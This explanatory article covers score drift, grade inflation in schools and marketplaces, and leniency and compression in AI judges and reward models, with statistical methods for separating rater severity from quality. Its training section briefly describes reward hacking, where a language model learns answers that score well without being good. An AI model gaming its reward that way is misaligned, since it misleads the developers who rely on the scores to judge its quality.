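# Grade Inflation and Score Drift in AI Evaluators

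## Grades, ratings and AI judge scores

Score drift is a change over time in the scores that evaluators give to work of the same quality. Its best-known form is grade inflation, the upward drift of marks in schools and universities, which education researchers have studied for decades. Score drift can occur wherever people or programs score work, including in AI development. Both people and language models (the text-producing systems behind chatbots) score language models' answers, and developers rely heavily on these scores to train the next model and decide whether it is fit for release. Rising scores can mean that the answers have improved, that the evaluators have become more lenient, or both.

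Some colleges responded to grade inflation by limiting the number of top grades or fixing the grade distribution in advance. AI developers could limit their evaluators' scores in the same ways. They could also regularly re-score the same old answers to check whether the evaluator has changed, which would be laborious for a college. Which method makes sense depends on where the scores come from and how people use them.

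### Scores in training

A language model first learns to predict the next word or word fragment in a very large amount of text, and then learns from example answers that people have written. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in their survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, why developers then train the model further. Written examples are expensive, and qualities like tone or politeness have no single right answer. Judging which of two answers is better is often much easier. In one of the survey's examples, a user asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change, and the rater prefers the second answer.

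Developers use a large collection of such choices to train a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and returns a number. The usual assumption about how the numbers relate to the choices is the Bradley–Terry–Luce model. If the rewards of answers A and B are r(A) and r(B), then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

Two responses with equal rewards have an even chance of being chosen, while a response that leads by one point has about a 73% chance, and one that leads by two points about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so adding 100 to every reward changes none of the predictions. As Liu and colleagues point out, comparisons can therefore determine only relative rewards. A reward of 3.2 means nothing by itself, and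 an average of 3.2 from one reward model cannot be compared with an average of 2.9 from another.

The next step is reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The language model writes answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes this as the second of two steps, and one that requires only prompts. People don't have to rate the new answers because the reward model does. This saves a great deal of labour, but it also means the language model is trained on the reward model's mistakes. The language model can then move towards answers that score well without being good, such as repetitive or very wordy ones, which is called reward hacking.

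An AI judge is a language model that a developer has prompted or trained to score or compare outputs, and it can replace human raters. Developers can train a reward model on its choices or use its scores directly as the reward. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer, so no judge is needed. Developers can also use scores to choose among answers without further training. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N answers to one prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest reward.

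### Scores in oversight

Developers also score finished models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that, for a ChatGPT update, an AI judge with web access checked the model's answers for factual errors. Other tests measured how often the model avoided disallowed content on deliberately hard prompts. OpenAI also compared biology test results with thresholds for dangerous capability and put the safeguards for its "High" level in place, with monitoring continuing after launch.

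Readers use release documents in large part to compare a model with earlier ones. In its release document for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic called the model its most aligned to date on an automated behavioral audit, with better scores than three named predecessors. On the same kind of audit, Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 slightly worse than Opus 5 on overall misaligned behavior and better than Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a public tool of this kind, in which a model generates long test scenarios for the model being tested.

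Comparisons like these require a measure that doesn't change. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, so readers generally should not compare scores from older documents directly with newer ones. Scores can also change because of mistakes. On September 22, 2026, OpenAI revised the published results of its GPT-6 Astra model on HealthBench, a test of health answers, because someone had misconfigured the earlier evaluation.

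### Severity and compression

Severity is an evaluator's general tendency to score low, and leniency is the opposite. If two teachers mark the same essays and one scores nearly every essay about eight points lower, that teacher is more severe, even if both rank the essays in the same order.

AI judges differ widely in how severely they grade. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve AI judges scored 977 Brazilian practice-exam essays on a scale from 0 to 1000. The most lenient, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above the human reference scores, and the most severe, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 points below, a spread of 219 points. Yet all twelve correlated with the human scores about equally well (between 0.47 and 0.56), because correlation doesn't measure severity. Taking 200 points off every score would leave it unchanged. On a second set of essays, in English, two trained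 human raters differed in average severity by about 1% of the scale, while the spread among the AI judges was 15% to 33%.

Psychometrics, the study of mental measurement, has a standard way of writing this down. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, apply it to nine language models that rated social media comments for hate speech. The logarithm of the odds that a rater picks one response category over the category just below it is

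$$\theta-\delta-\alpha-\tau$$

where θ is the hatefulness of the comment, δ the difficulty of the survey question, α the severity of the rater and τ the threshold for that category. Severity is here one number per rater, which the model subtracts from everything the rater sees. In these terms the simplest kind of score drift is a change in α.

Scores are compressed when they crowd into a narrow part of the scale, so that different work gets the same mark, as when a teacher gives nearly everyone an A. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) took 5,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and had twelve models rate every answer separately. On a ten-point scale, some strong judges averaged between 7 and 8 even for the rejected answers. On a five-point scale, Llama 70B gave the preferred answer a higher score in 50.1%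 of pairs and an equal or higher score in 92.6%, so 42.5% of pairs were ties. Girrbach and colleagues' explanation is that most answers look strong when a judge sees them alone.

Scores can also cluster below the top of the scale. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which AI raters avoided both extremes and favored the middle. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 15 Thai bar exam answers only two different scores, 3.5 and 7.5, on a scale with half-point steps. Its written justifications were still coherent legal analysis. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) found a more extreme case when they replaced one version of the Mistral Small model with the next. The new judge gave 93% of 300 research proposals the same score, but its comments remained specific to each proposal,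 so reading them would not have revealed the problem.

### Absolute, relative and fixed scales

An evaluator's marks also depend on the rule for handing them out.

| Rule | How it works | Classroom example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute scoring | Each item meets or misses a stated standard, whatever the other items are like | 90 points earns an A, even if the whole class gets there | OpenAI compares a model's biology results with a capability threshold |
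| Relative scoring | Each item's score depends on its position among other items | A teacher ranks the essays from best to worst | A rater picks the better of two answers |
| Fixed-distribution scoring | Relative scoring in which the share of items at each mark is set in advance | A forced curve: 20% get an A, 50% a B, 30% a C | A pipeline always keeps the top 30% of proposals, as in Zhang and Yang's test |
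| Cap | An upper limit on the share of top marks or on the average mark, with the rest left free | At most 20% may get an A, but everyone else may get a B | An AI judge may give 10 out of 10 to at most one answer in ten |

If an evaluator becomes half a point more lenient on every item, absolute scores rise by half a point, but rankings and fixed shares stay the same. This makes a fixed distribution attractive, but rankings and fixed shares also stay the same when every item really improves by half a point. A curve that gives 20% of the class an A does so whether the class is weak or brilliant. A cap is milder and has no effect until marks reach the limit.

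A fixed share also doesn't determine which items are selected. In the Mistral replacement that Zhang and Yang studied, the share stayed at 30%, but 59% of the selected proposals changed. Even in their most stable case, a move from one version of the Qwen model to the next, 37% changed.

### Why a rising average is ambiguous

A change in the mean score is the sum of a change in the work and a change in the standard. The mean alone cannot separate them. Suppose last year's answers averaged 7.0 when an evaluator scored them, and this year's average 7.6. Now give last year's answers to today's evaluator, and suppose they come out at 7.4. Those answers have not changed, so the extra 0.4 must come from the standard. What remains is the gap between the two sets of answers as today's evaluator sees them:

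$$7.6-7.0=\underbrace{(7.6-7.4)}_{\text{work: }0.2}+\underbrace{(7.4-7.0)}_{\text{standard: }0.4}$$

Leniency accounted for two thirds of the apparent progress in this example. In a real case, it can account for all of it, or even hide a decline. Judges can also become stricter. When Sunkavalli compared the scores that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its successor, Sonnet 4.6, gave the same essays, the newer model's average was 133 points lower out of 1000. If a school had switched from one to the other between two equally good year groups, student writing would have appeared to get much worse.

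*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a team that sees an AI judge's average score for its product fall, either because the product got worse or because the judge changed. If the team wrongly blames the product, it withdraws a sound version, and if it wrongly blames the judge, users are left with the fault. The team can check whether the judge changed by having it rescore items that never change, because only a change in the judge can move those scores.

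The calculation assumes that the standard moved equally for both sets of answers, so that last year's evaluator would have given this year's answers 7.2. If it had given them 7.5, the standard would have moved by only 0.1 on the new answers, and the work would have improved by 0.5 by last year's standard.

There are good reasons to doubt the assumption in particular cases. Sunkavalli compared AI judges with human raters on four English essay sets. Relative to the humans, the judges were harsher on strong essays than on weak ones in two sets, harsher on weak essays in one, and showed neither pattern in the other. If this year's answers are better than last year's, a change in that pattern will affect the two years' scores differently. Zhang and Yang found that a new version of the Gemma model was stricter than the old one by 0.30 standard deviations on reference items, some of which were built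 to be clean or flawed. On an ordinary pool, the difference was only 0.11, too small to distinguish from zero. If a model has trained against the evaluator, its new answers may also contain far more of whatever that evaluator overrates than its old answers do.

Average scores can also rise because the mix of tasks changes. Sievertsen (2022), in *Assessments in Education*, reports a study of Clemson University that attributed about a quarter of the rise in grades there to students choosing leniently marked subjects and another quarter to better students. It attributed the unexplained remainder, almost half, to leniency. An AI system's average could similarly rise if its users began to ask easier questions.

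### Price inflation and grade inflation

Economists measure price inflation by tracking the cost of a fixed basket of goods, and Tyner and Gershenson (2020) start from that idea in *Conceptualizing Grade Inflation*. In the example above, last year's answers are the basket, and their score rose from 7.0 to 7.4. Tyner and Gershenson call this dynamic grade inflation, where the relationship between grades and performance changes over time. They distinguish it from static grade inflation, where grades overstate performance at a single moment, and from differential grade inflation, where the relationship varies between schools or groups of students. Score drift is dynamic, so a judge whose scores are far too high shows no drift if they are too high by the same amount every year.

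Grade inflation differs from price inflation because grades have a maximum. UCLA Faculty Association's *Grade Inflation Is Not the Same as Price Inflation* (2026) reproduces a 1950s menu with soup at 15 cents, a hamburger at 50 cents and shrimp salad at $1.25. If every price rose tenfold, the shrimp salad would still be the most expensive of the three. Rising grades, however, bunch in the A range, as a column published by PBS puts it. If every mark on a ten-point scale rises by one point, the 9s and 10s all become 10s, and no later conversion can separate them. Some economists therefore prefer the term "grade compression", though Sievertsen objects that it leaves out the direction, since marks can also crowd together at the bottom.

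AI scores fit this pattern only partly. An AI judge's ten-point scale has a ceiling, as a teacher's grading scale does. A reward model's scores generally have no ceiling or fixed zero, so they can rise as prices do and still distinguish good answers from better ones.

The comparison with grades is even weaker on motives. Students want good marks for admission and jobs, and Sievertsen notes that high marks reflect well on teachers and can bring schools money or future students. An AI judge has no salary or enrolment to protect, so if it becomes more lenient, the cause must be something else, such as a new model version or a reworded instruction.

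To check whether standards had slipped, a teacher would have to find last year's essays and spend days marking them again, ideally without remembering the old marks. Re-scoring a thousand old answers with a strong AI judge costs about $1.56 at the prices Li gives, or $0.00156 per call. But the old judge may be harder to keep than the old answers. One of the twelve models in Sunkavalli's study became unavailable partway through, when its provider closed off access to it as a legacy version.

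## How grade inflation is measured, what causes it and what it does

### The rise in American grades

In 1960, A's made up 15% of letter grades at American colleges, and by 2009 they made up 43%. *Strategic Evaluation* (Laufer, Levy and colleagues, 2023) takes these figures from a study of 200 schools, which found a steeper rise at private colleges even after allowing for selectivity. At Harvard, about 60% of undergraduate grades were A's by 2025, up from less than a quarter 20 years earlier (Fortune, 2025). *Easy A's, Less Pay* (Denning, Nesbit and colleagues, 2026) puts the rise in grade point average (GPA) since the mid-1980s at 0.48 points for high schools and 0.35 for colleges, on the American scale where an A counts as 4, a B as 3 and an F as 0.

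College grades did not rise steadily. *Is the Sky Falling?* (2013), which analyzed four nationally representative samples, found that in the decades after 1972 grades rose at high schools but generally fell at four-year colleges. Studies probably disagree partly because they cover different years. *Why Have College Completion Rates Increased?* (Denning, Eide and colleagues, 2022) cites data in which college GPAs barely changed between the early 1970s and the early 1990s and then climbed.

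### Higher grades for the same exam score

Denning, Eide and colleagues turned to grades to explain why college graduation rates had risen. Of the students who entered college in 1991, 52.0% graduated within six years, compared with 59.7% of those who entered in 2010. Yet most of the things that affect graduation were getting worse. Entering students had slightly lower mathematics scores, students studied less and did more paid work, and colleges had a few more students per teacher.

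National surveys of the high school classes of 1992 and 2004 show that the college graduation rate rose by 3.77 percentage points between the two classes, although changes in the students and their colleges predicted a fall of 1.92 points. First-year GPA rose from 2.44 to 2.65, which statistically accounted for 3.57 of the 3.77 points. This doesn't prove that higher grades caused the additional graduations, but there is an obvious mechanism. Colleges typically dismiss students whose GPA stays below about 2.0, so a small rise in grades keeps some of them enrolled.

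The higher grades could still have reflected better students. To check, the researchers used records from nine large public universities, where first-year GPA rose by 0.019 points a year between 1990 and 2000. When they compared students with the same entrance test scores, home area, major and first-semester courses, GPA still rose by 0.014 points a year. But entrance tests measure what students know when they arrive, and students in later years might have learned more at university.

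Final exam scores from a public liberal arts college provide the missing measure of learning. The college had records for 14,193 students who entered between 2001 and 2012. In two required science courses, machines or teams of staff marked the finals, which changed little from year to year. A question-by-question comparison showed that 9 of the 12 finals in each course were identical to one from another year. Among students who got the same score on the same exam, those who took it later received higher course grades, by 0.060 points per year. At a steady rate, that adds up to 0.66 points between the first and last entering classes, or two thirds of the way from a B to an A.

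This rules out both an easier exam and better learning of whatever the exam tested as explanations. But the final counted for only 20% to 26% of the course grade, and students may have become better at the homework or other work that made up the rest. If copies of old exams circulated, the case for leniency would be stronger, because later students would have needed less knowledge to reach the same score.

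The rate of 0.060 is also unlikely to hold for colleges in general. Across all first-year courses at this college, grades rose by only 0.021 points a year after similar adjustments, which included exam scores, though the exams were not identical. Denning, Eide and colleagues conclude that lower standards explain much of the national rise in graduation, but they accept that students elsewhere may have learned more.

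### Why instructors and schools raise grades

Universities use students' ratings of their instructors in decisions about tenure and contracts. *Degrading the Grade* (Morrill, 2026) cites research in which teachers who gave higher grades got better ratings and teachers who taught more effectively got worse ones. It also cites another study, in which ratings correlated about three times as strongly with an instructor's leniency as with the instructor's effect on learning.

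Enrolment also affects grades, because students choose courses partly by how generously instructors mark, and an instructor may need enough students to keep an elective running. At the University of Kentucky, researchers estimated that professors raise grades to attract students when demand is low and lower them to deter students when demand is high. When Cornell posted the median grade for each course online, students moved into leniently graded courses, and Morrill reports that this shift produced about 45% of the rise in grades that followed.

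Professors may also inflate grades to avoid the trouble of defending a low mark, since a C can lead to emails, meetings and appeals. Franz (2007), in *Grade Inflation under the Threat of Students' Nuisance*, models this as a game in which the threat of pestering is enough to make a professor raise the grade. Students in the game are more likely to study little and pester when they know that the professor is lenient.

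Schools have their own reasons to tolerate grade inflation. Laufer and colleagues point out that high marks help graduates find jobs and that contented alumni donate money. More states have also begun to tie college funding to the number of students who finish, and relaxing standards is an easy way to raise that number. This funding can't be the whole explanation, though, since Denning, Eide and colleagues found rising grades at every type of college except for-profit ones. As Laufer and colleagues describe it, the student and the evaluator both gain from a high mark, while nobody protects the interests of society, which relies on the grade.

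Suppose one instructor becomes strict again. Ratings and enrolment fall, complaints increase, and the students in that course have worse transcripts than their friends. Strict grading would make an A mean more, but one course among about thirty on a transcript hardly changes what an employer can learn from it. So an instructor who wants everyone to be strict can still have good reason to be lenient. This is a collective action problem, in which each person's best choice leaves the group worse off, and Harvard (2026) used the term in its proposal to cap A's. Yang and Yip (2003), in *An Economic Theory of Grade Inflation*, apply the same reasoning to whole universities. A university that gives weak students good grades helps them get better jobs and ignores that this lowers the value of a good grade.

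### A signalling model

A school can have reason to inflate grades even without competitors. *A Signaling Theory of Grade Inflation* (Chan, Li and Suen, 2005) shows this with a model of a single school whose graduates apply to fully rational employers.

The school has good and mediocre students. The share of good students is $\varphi_F$ in a strong year and a smaller share, $\varphi_U$, in a weak year. The school knows which kind of year it is, but employers see only how many A's it gave. They pay each graduate the average worth of graduates with the same grade. The school can give A's to a share $\varphi_F$ or $\varphi_U$ of its students. It inflates grades when it chooses $\varphi_F$ in a weak year, so that some mediocre students get A's. It wants high wages for all its graduates but gives a good student's wage R times as much weight as a mediocre student's, with R greater than 1, perhaps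 because very successful alumni bring it fame and money.

Suppose a school has 100 students, of whom 60 are good in a strong year and 40 in a weak one, and the two kinds of year are equally likely. A good graduate is worth $90,000 to an employer and a mediocre one $45,000. The school gives good students' pay four times the weight of mediocre students' pay (R = 4). Suppose also that employers who see 60 A's pay $85,000 to each graduate with an A. If the school inflates grades in a weak year, 20 mediocre students gain $40,000 each, or $800,000 in total. The 40 good students lose $5,000 each, or $200,000 in total, which the school counts as $800,000. The school is therefore indifferent between inflating and grading honestly.

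In this example the balance holds only if the school inflates in half of its weak years. If it inflated more often, employers would pay less for an A and honest grading would become the better choice. If it inflated less often, an A would be worth more and inflating would pay. In general, with π as the probability of a strong year, the probability that the school inflates in a weak one is

$$p^*=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{\varphi_F}{\varphi_U}\cdot\frac{1}{R-1}$$

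or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. A school with a reputation for strong classes has a high π and so inflates more often, because employers find its many A's believable. Inflation is also more common when the share of good students varies a lot, and less common when the school cares more about its best students. The wage gap between good and mediocre graduates makes no difference. Chan and colleagues add that a school risks more if employers can easily expose an undeserved A, which may be why physics departments mark more strictly than sociology departments.

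Grade inflation helps mediocre students but hurts good students and the school itself. In weak years the school does no better than if it graded honestly, and in strong years its students who deserve A's earn $85,000 instead of $90,000. It would be better off if it could commit to honest grading, but employers have no way to check that its grades are honest. In the published version, Chan, Li and Suen (2007) add that employers also assign people to jobs less efficiently, and that inflation at one school makes it easier for another to inflate. The reasoning also applies to auditors and stock analysts, whose clients want favourable verdicts, and perhaps to ratings on online marketplaces.

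The model explains why grades are exaggerated at a given time, but only indirectly why they rise over decades. To explain the rise, Chan and colleagues suggest that students and parents have come to expect more for their money and that course evaluations have gained influence. Not everyone agrees that strategic grading is harmful on balance. A VoxEU column argues that the freedom to inflate grades can lead schools to invest more in teaching, and that employers may be better off than if every grade were fully informative.

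### What differences between instructors may reveal

Morrill compares instructors who teach the same course. In spring 2025, one instructor of Principles of Microeconomics at North Carolina State University gave A's to 16.7% of students, and another gave A's to 80.5%. Differences between their students could explain some of the gap, but Morrill doubts they could explain all of it.

Morrill's explanation involves the effort of marking. The hard cases are those near the line between an A and a B. An instructor who gives nearly everyone an A, or nearly no one, has few such cases to decide. Morrill assumes that the right share of A's is one half and that marking is also hardest there. Instructor i then gives A's to a share

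$$g_i=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{b_i}{\mu_i-2\theta_i}$$

where b is the pull towards leniency from ratings and enrolment, μ is how much the instructor cares about marking properly and θ is how costly careful marking is. The pull can be negative, for instance for a senior professor who would like a smaller class.

With b = 0.1 and μ = 1, an instructor who finds marking effortless (θ = 0) gives 60% A's, and one who finds it burdensome (θ = 0.3) gives 75%. With the opposite pull, b = −0.1, they give 40% and 25%. A department split equally between the two values of b averages 50% A's at either value of θ, so a dean who looks only at the average would miss the problem.

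A wide spread across sections may therefore mean that some instructors are avoiding careful marking, but it is weak evidence by itself, because the model produces a spread even when marking takes no effort, and honest disagreement about standards would widen it. A better test would be to give instructors assistants or automatic marking. If effort is the problem, strict and lenient instructors should both move towards the middle. The spread also can't be used to detect drift that all instructors share.

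### What lenient teachers do to their students

Denning, Nesbit and colleagues studied 868,217 high school students in Los Angeles from 2004 to 2013 and 801,899 in Maryland from 2013 to 2023. The Maryland records continue into college and employment.

To estimate leniency, they predict each student's mathematics or English grade from that year's standardised test score, earlier test scores and grades, and other facts such as absences and suspensions. What remains is partly the teacher's doing:

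$$\text{grade}=\text{predicted grade}+\text{teacher's leniency}+\text{chance}$$

A teacher whose students regularly get better grades than predicted has high average inflation. The researchers calculate pass-mark inflation the same way, but the outcome is whether the student passed the course with a D or better. They estimate a teacher's leniency in any given year from the teacher's other years, so that one unusual class can't affect both the estimate and the students' later results.

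They then compare students who had more and less lenient teachers, holding constant the students' earlier records and how much the teachers usually improve test scores and behaviour. They include both kinds of inflation at once, so they estimate the effect of average inflation among teachers who are equally likely to pass a student, and the effect of pass-mark inflation among teachers who are equally generous on average.

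The table shows the effect of one year with mathematics and English teachers who are one standard deviation more lenient. "None clear" means the estimate was too close to zero to distinguish from chance.

| Outcome | Average inflation, Los Angeles | Average inflation, Maryland | Pass-mark inflation, Los Angeles | Pass-mark inflation, Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next mathematics test (standard deviations) | −0.024 | None clear | None clear | None clear |
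| Next English test (standard deviations) | −0.021 | −0.008 | None clear | None clear |
| Repeats the year (percentage points) | None clear | −0.1 | −1.2 | −0.4 |
| Finishes high school within five years (percentage points) | −0.8 | −0.1 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Takes the SAT college entrance test (percentage points) | −0.5 | −0.5 | None clear | None clear |
| In college one year after high school (percentage points) | No data | −0.6 | No data | None clear |
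| Yearly earnings one year after high school | No data | −$56 | No data | +$40 |
| Yearly earnings six years after high school | No data | −$145 | No data | None clear |

Two of the Los Angeles figures, the 0.5-point changes in finishing high school and in taking the SAT, are less certain than the rest.

These effects are small for one student. In Los Angeles, the loss in mathematics scores from average inflation is about a fifth of the gain from having teachers who are one standard deviation better at raising test scores. But the effects add up across a teacher's students. Denning, Nesbit and colleagues estimate that a teacher whose average inflation is one standard deviation higher reduces students' lifetime earnings by a total of $213,872 for each year of teaching, or roughly $2,300 for each of about 92 students. The estimate assumes that the percentage loss in earnings in the first six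 years after high school lasts for a whole career.

The losses probably occur because students work less when good grades are easy to get. Morrill cites a study of classes with the same course and instructor, which found that students studied about half as much when the class expected an A as when it expected a C. Average inflation lowered later test scores by similar amounts for students with weak and strong earlier grades, and it reduced college enrolment more among the weaker students.

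Students whose teachers gave unexpectedly good grades did worse the following year. They should have done better if the leniency measure instead reflected teaching that tests miss, such as how to work in groups. Earlier grades and other facts left out of the prediction showed almost no sign that stronger students chose certain teachers. Denning, Nesbit and colleagues also cite more direct evidence from a study at the US Naval Academy, which assigns students to instructors at random. Students of more generous graders there tended to do worse in follow-on courses.

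The study compares teachers working at the same time, when colleges and employers could still assume roughly what an A meant, so it doesn't measure the effect of the long national rise in grades. If every teacher became more lenient, colleges and employers would adjust, and the effect on earnings could be quite different. The loss of motivation would probably remain, since a student who can get an A with less work has less reason to study, regardless of how other teachers grade.

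### Students near failing

The argument for leniency is much stronger for a student close to failing. A student who fails a course gets no credit and must retake it, and can't get a diploma without credit in key courses. A high standard can also discourage students who are unable to reach it, though it can motivate those who are able. Failure was common in Los Angeles, where students failed 32% of mathematics courses and 21% of English courses.

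There, pass-mark inflation cut the share of students who repeated a year by about a tenth. It didn't measurably lower their later test scores, so the extra passes seem to have done little harm to learning. The benefits went mostly to students whose grades had been below the median before high school. In Maryland, where students pass about 97% of their courses, the effects were smaller but in the same direction.

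Pass-mark inflation in Maryland raised enrolment in two-year college programmes by 0.3 percentage points one year after high school, but it lowered enrolment in four-year programmes by 0.2 points and bachelor's degree completion by 0.3 points. The gain in earnings was clear only for the first three years. Denning, Nesbit and colleagues suggest that a diploma helps people find work at first and matters less once employers have seen what they can do.

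Something similar may have happened in colleges. Denning, Eide and colleagues found that GPA matters most for graduation between about 1.0 and 2.5, the range that includes the usual cutoff for dismissal. Some of the additional graduates would probably have left without a degree under the old standards. They may know less than earlier graduates, but demand for graduates has grown. The researchers leave open whether society gained or lost.

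Even average leniency has some evidence in its favour. Morrill cites a 2025 study by McKenzie and Allensworth, which found that, among equally effective teachers, more lenient grading slightly improved students' later outcomes. That conflicts with the Los Angeles and Maryland results, which also account for teachers' effectiveness, and the disagreement is unresolved. The evidence on lenient passing is more favourable, which matters when choosing a remedy because a cap on A's leaves the pass mark alone, whereas a forced curve can require some students to fail.

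## Drift in human ratings and preference data

Unlike teachers, whose students pressure them to give high marks, the people who rate an AI model's answers face no such pressure from the model. Whether their ratings still drift depends partly on who they are and why they are rating.

Paid annotators are often contractors or crowdworkers who score or compare answers, usually without knowing which model wrote them. Unlike teachers, they don't get complaints about low scores or benefit from giving high ones, but they share teachers' reluctance to spend effort on hard cases. Employers check their work, often by comparing it with other annotators' choices. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, point out that such checks don't remove a bias that many annotators share. If a whole group slowly becomes more lenient, an annotator who keeps to the old standard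 will disagree with the rest.

Users who click a thumbs-up in a chat product are judging answers to their own questions, and no employer checks their ratings. They resemble students rating an instructor more than teachers grading an essay. The model is in the instructor's position, and training can push it towards whatever earns good ratings.

### Ratings in online marketplaces

Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022) found that buyers' average ratings of sellers rose substantially in five online marketplaces. Their main case is a large market for freelance work such as programming and data entry, where employers rate workers from one to five stars. The share of workers with a perfect rating grew from 33% to 85% in six years.

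The freelancers might have improved. To find out, the researchers looked for measures of employers' satisfaction that were less likely to inflate. For one of these, the platform added a private question asking whether the employer would work with the freelancer again on a similar project. At first, neither the freelancer nor other employers could see the answers. Over ten months the average private score fell, while the average public score for the same jobs rose. In the 2019 draft of the paper, 28.4% of the employers who privately said they would definitely not rehire someone had publicly given that person four or more stars. The researchers' undated slides put the share at 24% of "dissatisfied employers". Almost no employers gave a freelancer a good private rating and a bad public one.

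The second measure was the text of the reviews. The researchers trained a program on early reviews to predict the number of stars from the words, then applied it to later ones. If employers had become happier, they should have written more positive reviews, and the predicted stars should have risen too. The predicted stars did rise, but much less than the actual stars. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015, according to the 2020 draft.

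The drafts differ on how much of the increase came from lower standards. *Reputation in the Long-Run*, an early version by Filippas and Horton, attributed at least 35% to 45% of the increase to lower standards, and the 2019 and 2020 drafts attributed more than half. Janssen and Ribar (2025), in *Expertise, accuracy, and reputation inflation in the wine market*, summarize the published finding as "much of" the rise. The text method will underestimate inflation if words inflate too, so that "great" comes to mean "fine". It could overestimate inflation if employers stop mentioning an improvement, such as punctuality, once they take it for granted.

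### Why employers stopped giving low marks

Filippas and colleagues explain the rise with a model of an employer who has received bad work. The employer reports it honestly if

$$b>c\,\Delta w$$

where b is the value the employer places on telling the truth, Δw is the pay a worker loses because of bad feedback, and c is how much each dollar of that loss bothers the employer. Suppose b is 10 and c is 0.1. If bad feedback costs the worker $50, the employer's discomfort is 5 and the report is honest. If it costs the worker $200, the discomfort is 20 and the employer gives good feedback instead.

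A dislike of giving bad marks explains why ratings are too high, but for them to keep rising, a given mark has to become more harmful. The average rating in this market rose from about 3.7 to 4.8 stars, so four stars went from above average to well below it. An employer who once gave four stars as mild praise would now hurt the worker's prospects by doing so, and may give five instead. That raises the average further and makes four stars look even worse.

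This explanation could be tested after the ten months, when the platform began showing future employers each worker's average private score. It released the scores in batches, so workers generally couldn't tell who had given which score. Private scores started to rise immediately, while the tone of written reviews changed little. According to the 2019 draft, the average would reach the maximum in about seven years at that rate. The batching makes fear of retaliation an unlikely cause. Filippas and colleagues conclude that employers' wish not to harm workers is enough to produce inflation.

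This cause should be weak among people who rate AI outputs, because a low score for a chatbot's answer doesn't threaten anyone's livelihood. It may be stronger where annotators review example answers that other annotators wrote.

### Drift when no one's job depends on the score

Ratings can also inflate in less personal settings. Janssen and Ribar studied about 5.45 million English-language reviews on the wine platform Vivino. The average rating rose from 3.67 stars in 2014 to 3.86 in 2020, but the rating predicted from the text stayed at about 3.76. The rise was much smaller than in the freelance market, as Filippas and colleagues' explanation would suggest. Expert reviewers' ratings rose by 0.20 stars and other users' by 0.15, although Janssen and Ribar had expected experts to be more resistant. They identified experts by measures such as number of followers.

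The closest parallel to paid annotation is an experiment in O'Connor and Cheema's *Do Evaluations Rise With Experience?* (2018). Participants rated short stories in random order over two weeks, and their ratings became more positive even though the later stories were no better on average. The study also found rising scores in 20 seasons of the television show *Dancing With the Stars*, with 5,511 scores from three regular judges, and in 991 university course sections, where grades rose as the same instructor repeated a course. The researchers' explanation is that judging becomes easier with practice, and raters seem to mistake that ease for quality in the work (Association for Psychological Science, *Ratings Rise Over Time Because They Feel Easier to Make*).

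An annotator who scores chatbot answers every day for weeks is in much the same position as the people who read the stories. But this drift needn't raise a whole dataset's scores year after year. New annotators start from a stricter standard than the experienced ones they replace, so if annotators stay for about the same length of time each year, the average can remain steady even though each person becomes more lenient. If a company started keeping its annotators longer, its scores would rise. Experience on a review platform may have a similar effect for social reasons, since *Inflation in Reputation Systems?* found that newcomers who were not yet part of the community were less likely to inflate their ratings.

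### Separating the rater from the answer

Researchers in educational measurement use the term "rater effects" for the ways raters distort scores. Severity is the simplest. Fatigue can make a rater harsher, more generous or less careful towards the end of a session, and a rater's standard can also drift between sessions.

Even when each rater's severity stays constant, average scores can be distorted if different raters see different items. The American Association for Physician Leadership describes an example from the film site MovieLens. Better films attract a more knowledgeable and critical audience, which lowers the films' average ratings. The proposed correction compares each user's ratings with the average for the same films, then raises the ratings of strict users. An AI developer would have the same problem if it sent the best answers to its strictest experts.

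The many-facet Rasch model does this more systematically by estimating the quality of the items and the severity of the raters together. Its simplest form is the formula that Sachdeva and Boudol used for hate speech ratings, without the term for the difficulty of the survey question. If $P_{ijk}$ is the probability that rater j gives answer i the score k, then

$$\ln\frac{P_{ijk}}{P_{ij(k-1)}}=\theta_i-\alpha_j-\tau_k$$

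Here θ is the quality of the answer, and α and τ are still the rater's severity and the threshold. A program searches for the values that make the recorded scores most likely. If a pass-or-fail rating has a threshold of 0 and the answer has a quality of 1, a lenient rater with severity −1 has an 88% chance of passing the answer, and a strict rater with severity 1 has a 50% chance.

The estimates depend on overlap between raters. Suppose rater A gives answer 1 a 7 and answer 2 an 8, while rater B gives answer 2 a 6 and answer 3 a 7. Answers 1 and 3 have the same score, but B scored the shared answer two points lower than A did, so A would probably have given answer 3 a 9. In practice, one shared answer is far too few because a single score may be a fluke, but the same reasoning applies with hundreds.

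Drift makes overlap even more important. Researchers can model drift by giving each rater a separate severity for each month. But if raters score one set of answers in January and a completely different set in June, researchers can't tell from the data whether the answers improved while the raters became stricter, or neither changed. Adding 1 to both the quality of every June answer and every rater's June severity leaves θ − α unchanged, so the model predicts exactly the same scores. Researchers can separate the two explanations only if raters score some of the same answers in both months. If researchers instead assume that severity is constant, the model will treat any drift that the raters share as a change in the answers.

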